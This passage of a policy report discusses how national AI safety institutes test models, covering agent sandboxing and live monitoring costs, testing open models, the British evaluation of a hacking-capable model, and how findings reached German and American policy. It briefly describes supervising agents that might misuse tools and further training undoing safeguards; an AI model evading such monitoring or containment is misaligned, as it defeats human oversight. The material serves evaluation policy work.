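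Much of the written advice is already free. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) tells testers to work out in advance how an agent might misuse its tools, to give it passwords that expire quickly and to rehearse emergency shutdowns. It also warns them not to rely on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards. It came out in November, less than four months after the British incident.

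Following the advice costs money, mostly for staff. OpenAI estimates that its live monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored, and its staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)). The same percentage would add $1,000 to the cost of ten attempts at The Last Ones in the example above, which is affordable. Employing enough people to respond within 30 minutes, day and night, would cost a small institute far more. It can avoid most of this expense by running agents only during working hours, or by running only tests in which the model answers questions without using tools.

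### Testing open models

Anyone can download an open model, so an institute doesn't need the developer's permission to test it. It can keep the same version for years, repeat a test exactly and retrain the model to see whether its safeguards still work. Developers of closed models rarely give outsiders that much freedom. In October 2026 the British institute, AISI, did this kind of work on open protein models. It reported that removing dangerous material from their training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it.

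Open models are also fairly close to the leading ones, at least in hacking ability. In July, AISI reported that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

A newer institute can therefore practise on models good enough for its results to matter. It can test whether safeguards work in Swahili, compare judge models with human graders or check a local company's chatbot built on an open model. The American government's new pre-release review covers only closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026), so open ones may get less official attention. Britain and America have still jointly tested one open model, Kimi K3.

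Open models are a poor substitute in other ways. If a ministry uses a closed American model, an institute learns little about the safety of the ministry's chatbot by testing an open Chinese one. The institute also can't get a dangerous flaw fixed before release, because people have already downloaded the model by the time it is tested. The largest open models need expensive machines, though an institute can pay a provider to run them. An open model that can hack needs the same careful supervision as a closed one, but the developer has no filters it can switch back on.

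For national security, though, the delay can be useful. If open models are still four to seven months behind at hacking, an ability like the one Britain found in Mythos in April would reach anyone with a suitable computer between August and November. A newer institute could treat a British finding as an early warning, then test each new open model to see whether it gives criminals at home the same ability. The institute would need a comparable test, a safe place to run it and a few good engineers, but it wouldn't have to ask Anthropic or the White House for a model.

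## Whether more testing capacity reaches policy sooner

More tools, staff and model access can speed up testing, but this helps policy only if the results reach someone who is about to make a decision. A government that learns of a dangerous AI ability months before criminals can use it still has to act on the warning. It therefore makes sense to call work policy-relevant only if it can inform a specific decision in time, such as a health ministry's choice of a chatbot in March. "The government's approach to AI" is too broad to count.

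Careful research can easily arrive too late to inform a policy decision. Alliancy's *L'IA promet d'accélérer l'évaluation des réformes, les données françaises freinent encore* describes a French scheme that helps pupils at vocational schools find work. The employment agency started a trial in about 300 schools in 2020, using a random draw to make the comparison fair. The scheme went nationwide in 2025, while the researchers were still waiting for data on pupils who had left school in 2023.

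### Starting from the decision

France's AI safety institute addressed this problem in its July 2026 paper for the Network, *What should evaluators prioritise when resources are limited?*, which covers limits on time, computing power, model access and expertise. The paper starts with the decision that an evaluation is meant to inform and the results that would change it. According to the UK AI Security Institute, evaluators should then begin with light tests to see whether anything is worth studying in more depth, and state the limits clearly in their report.

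Suppose the health ministry would reject any chatbot that misses more than 1% of dangerous drug combinations. The institute starts with 30 questions. If the chatbot misses three, the institute can stop and advise against it, because a chatbot with a true error rate of 1% would miss three or more in only about one of every 300 such 30-question tests.

If the chatbot misses none, the institute learns much less. A chatbot that misses almost 10% of combinations still has about a 5% chance of getting all 30 right. To show with similar confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the institute would need the chatbot to answer about 300 questions without a mistake. A light test can therefore quickly show that a product is bad but can't show that it is good enough, and the report to the ministry should explain this. If the ministry would buy the chatbot whatever the result, the institute can skip the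 test.

Stating limits also matters in long evaluations. AISI, the British institute, reported that Mythos failed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment. AISI explained that the model had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so the test showed little about its ability to attack the equipment. Without that explanation, an official might have concluded that power stations were safe from Mythos.

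### From test to publication

The British test of Mythos has the shortest documented interval, at six days. The software developer Willison (2026) had discussed the findings on a blog by 14 April. The Network's collective work has taken much longer.

| Work | Starting point | Publication | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| British test of Mythos | Model announced, 7 April 2026 | 13 April 2026 | 6 days |
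| Singapore's paper on testing AI systems | Directors' meeting, December 2025 | 8 July 2026 | About 7 months |
| Second joint testing exercise | February 2025 | Full report in 2026 | At least 10 months |
| Third joint testing exercise | July 2025 | Full report in 2026 | At least 5 months |

The Network published a shorter report on the second exercise in 2025, so other testers didn't have to wait for the full one.

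The six-day interval excludes the years the British institute had spent building its tests and the early access that Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* says it had. These intervals therefore don't show that one institute works faster than ten.

The tasks were also graded differently. A program can check whether a model has found a hidden flag, but people graded the third exercise by hand in nine languages. Several institutes then had to analyse the results and write them up together. These institutes were mainly trying to improve their methods, so they had less reason to hurry than an institute testing a model that was in the news.

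A fairer comparison would count the days between testers receiving a model and an official receiving a usable answer. AISI's post on Mythos gives neither date. Ministers may have heard about Mythos privately well before 13 April.

### What the Mythos findings changed

Governments responded to Mythos within weeks, but it is hard to tell how much the British test contributed. Anthropic had already said the model was too dangerous for general release, and the British findings followed so soon afterwards that either could explain the response.

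The most direct evidence is other governments' interest in learning from the institute. Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, credited the evaluation for that interest, according to Reuters. Her department runs the institute, so she had a reason to praise it, but she was also in a good position to know which governments had been in touch. Their interest does not show that they changed any policy.

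Germany went further when its National Security Council decided on 8 June, eight weeks after the British findings, to create an institute. A government spokesman said the council had assessed what advanced AI models meant for the country's cybersecurity, according to Știrile ProTV's *O ţară europeană va înfiinţa un institut pentru securitatea IA*. Wählisch says the issue had gained wider attention in Germany during a debate about whether attackers could use Mythos against the financial system.

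The decision also had other reasons. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the Seoul statement of May 2024. A group of researchers had proposed a German institute in October 2025, six months before anyone outside Anthropic and its partners had heard of Mythos. Germany had also recorded about 334,000 cybercrime cases in the previous year.

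The British influence is clearer in the German institute's design than in the timing of the decision to create it. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute* reports that a large industry association called the British institute the explicit model for the German one. Pralle and colleagues also say that the initiative draws inspiration from it. Mythos probably helped turn an old promise into a decision, and the British institute's record gave Germany something to copy. This evidence does not show that Germany would have decided later if the British institute had published nothing about Mythos.

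The evidence from the United States is weaker. The New York Times reported in The Indian Express that the administration was considering rules with "some similarities" to the British approach. Gold (2026), in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*, says the administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Anthropic unveiled Mythos. Gold attributes the change to the model and to what Anthropic said about it, and does not mention the British test.

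On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order under which the government asks developers for early access, for up to 30 days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, mentions neither Mythos nor the British institute. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order also rules out compulsory licensing.

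The American institute had already been testing models for a few years, according to Reuters' *Trump administration to ask US AI firms to voluntarily submit models*, so the United States didn't need the British example to think of it, either. The British findings may have helped convince American officials that Anthropic wasn't exaggerating, but no public document shows that the findings changed the order.

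### Looking for a newer institute's effect

These are all possible effects of the oldest institute's work. None of the newer institutes' tests described so far clearly changed a rule, official guidance or a government purchase. This is only weak evidence that no such case exists, because a ministry that drops a chatbot after a bad result has little reason to announce it, and an institute may publish its report long before anyone acts on it.

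France's plans could provide an example of more testing capacity reaching policy sooner. LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l'IA* describes the French institute's programme for 2026 and 2027, which has 11 projects. In one, the institute will give testing tools to at least 16 national regulators that enforce the EU's AI Act. In another, it will help develop an open library for checking how well software detects AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

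The regulators have legal powers that the institute lacks. If one of them used the institute's tools to find a fault in a product and then ordered the company to fix it, the order would be easy to trace back to the test. So far this is only a plan, and regulators may not use the tools they are given.

### Faster research, advice and decisions

Faster research gives an institute its result sooner, faster advice gives officials a usable answer sooner, and a faster decision means the government acts sooner. An institute has the most control over the research and the least over the decision.

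In the earlier invented example, shared tools cut a first evaluation from 21 weeks to 13. If the ministry then takes three weeks to turn the report into a recommendation, the advice is ready in week 16 with the tools and week 24 without them. The tools determine whether the ministry has the advice in time only if it decides between those weeks, because an earlier decision would come before the advice even with the tools, and a later one could use the advice without them.

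The British institute, AISI, published both research results and advice in its Mythos post. It told organisations to install security updates, control who can use their systems and keep thorough logs, and referred them to a government scheme for basic protection. A hospital could read this advice the day it was published and still take months to update its computers.

#### Mandate

A finding can affect policy only if it reaches someone with the power to act on it. Wählisch asks which authority can demand a correction after German researchers discover a serious threat, when other agencies must get involved and when the public should be told. Wählisch warns that without a formal route from evaluation to action, the institute could do impressive research that changes nothing. It may also hesitate to criticise a company whose cooperation it needs.

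Giving Germany's institute legal powers could make developers as wary of it as they are of the EU AI Office. Germany has called the institute non-regulatory, but the two agencies that form its core have enforcement powers. The Federal Office for Information Security covers attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency covers unintended failures, such as medical software that misses a tumour, according to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*. Pralle and colleagues worry that developers will expect the Network Agency to use their disclosures against them.

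Under one proposal, the institute might give the two agencies only general findings about the risks of advanced AI. This would protect the institute's access to models, but an agency that hears only that "some models" have a flaw can't tell a particular company to fix it. Germany could reduce the problem by defining in advance a few emergencies in which the institute must name the model. Developers would then at least know the terms before they agreed to a test.

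#### Links to ministries

People who already work together pass on advice faster. Jade Leung of the British institute also advised Keir Starmer on AI while he was prime minister. Few newer institutes are likely to have such direct access to the head of government.

Germany is trying to build similar links. The institute formally started work on 31 August, 12 weeks after the council's decision. The government based the first phase in Berlin to keep it close to ministries and hasn't chosen a permanent site. The industry association Bitkom (2026) wants the institute to send regular reports to the Chancellery, the National Security Council and the digital, interior and defence ministries. This would probably speed up advice, provided the reports answer questions those offices are asking. If all five offices receive the same general report, each may assume that another will act on it.

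#### Political will

The American order shows how politics can delay a decision after officials have accepted there is a problem. Trump put off signing it on 21 May, saying he disliked parts of it and didn't want to weaken the country in its competition with China, according to Reuters. Gold reports that a May draft gave the government 90 days with each model instead of 30, and that many companies wanted less time. More test results wouldn't have settled that argument, because it was about how much delay companies should accept.

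The order gave officials 60 days to design the testing arrangements. They finished in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the arrangements were still not public.

At the end of September, the White House and six AI companies agreed on a separate set of voluntary measures, including internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and to aim for board reviews by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These auditors work for the companies, so their findings needn't pass through a government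 institute.

The Atlantic Council argues in an essay that countries can cooperate on shared testing methods now, even though political agreement will remain slow. That is probably right about the technical work. But the Council also says that guidance on AI is accumulating faster than anyone puts it into practice, and faster testing alone could add to the unused guidance. A newer institute can avoid some of this by focusing its tests on decisions that already have a date and someone responsible for them, such as the renewal of a ministry's software contract.

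### A study that could measure the effect

To find out whether extra testing capacity speeds up policy, researchers would have to compare institutes that received help with similar ones that didn't. They couldn't withhold free software such as Inspect, but they could study scarce help, such as an experienced engineer's time. If eight newer institutes wanted an engineer for two days a week, a random draw could give four of them the help in the first year and the other four in the second.

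| Stage | What to record |
|---|---|
| Research | Weeks from agreeing on the question to getting a checked result |
| Advice | Weeks from the result to a written answer that reaches the official |
| Decision | Weeks from the answer to the decision, whether the answer came in time, and whether it changed the official's plan |

To measure the last outcome, officials would write down, before each test starts, what they intend to do. This adds little work for an institute that follows the French advice, because it has already asked which results would change the decision. A second team should regrade a sample of the answers, since institutes could save time by checking less carefully.

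Suppose the institutes with an engineer cut their average testing time from 30 weeks to 18 during the first year, while the others go from 28 weeks to 24. The first group improved by 12 weeks, but the second improved by four without an engineer, perhaps because AI had become better at writing test code. The estimated effect of the engineer is therefore eight weeks. This method is called difference-in-differences, and Revillard's *Policy Evaluation* has a chapter on it. It works only if both groups would have improved by about the same amount without the engineers.

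That assumption could fail if one group got larger budgets, better access to models or easier questions. An election might also delay decisions in some countries, and a scare like the one over Mythos might speed them up in others. Without a random draw, keen ministries would be more likely to ask for an engineer, and they might have acted quickly without one. Researchers could then compare institutes of similar size working on similar decisions, but keenness is hard to measure.

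Even if the engineers are assigned by lot, eight institutes is a very small sample. If the engineers made no difference, the four institutes that got one would still be the four fastest about once in 70 draws, because there are 70 ways to choose four institutes from eight. A smaller difference between the groups could easily be luck. The study might detect a large saving in testing time, but eight institutes would probably advise on too few decisions in a year to show whether policy changed.

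Researchers could supplement the figures by interviewing officials and comparing successive drafts of a decision. For the American order, drafts or emails from 7 to 13 April, between Anthropic's announcement and the British findings, would be especially useful. If officials were already planning to vet models then, they can't have got the idea from those findings.
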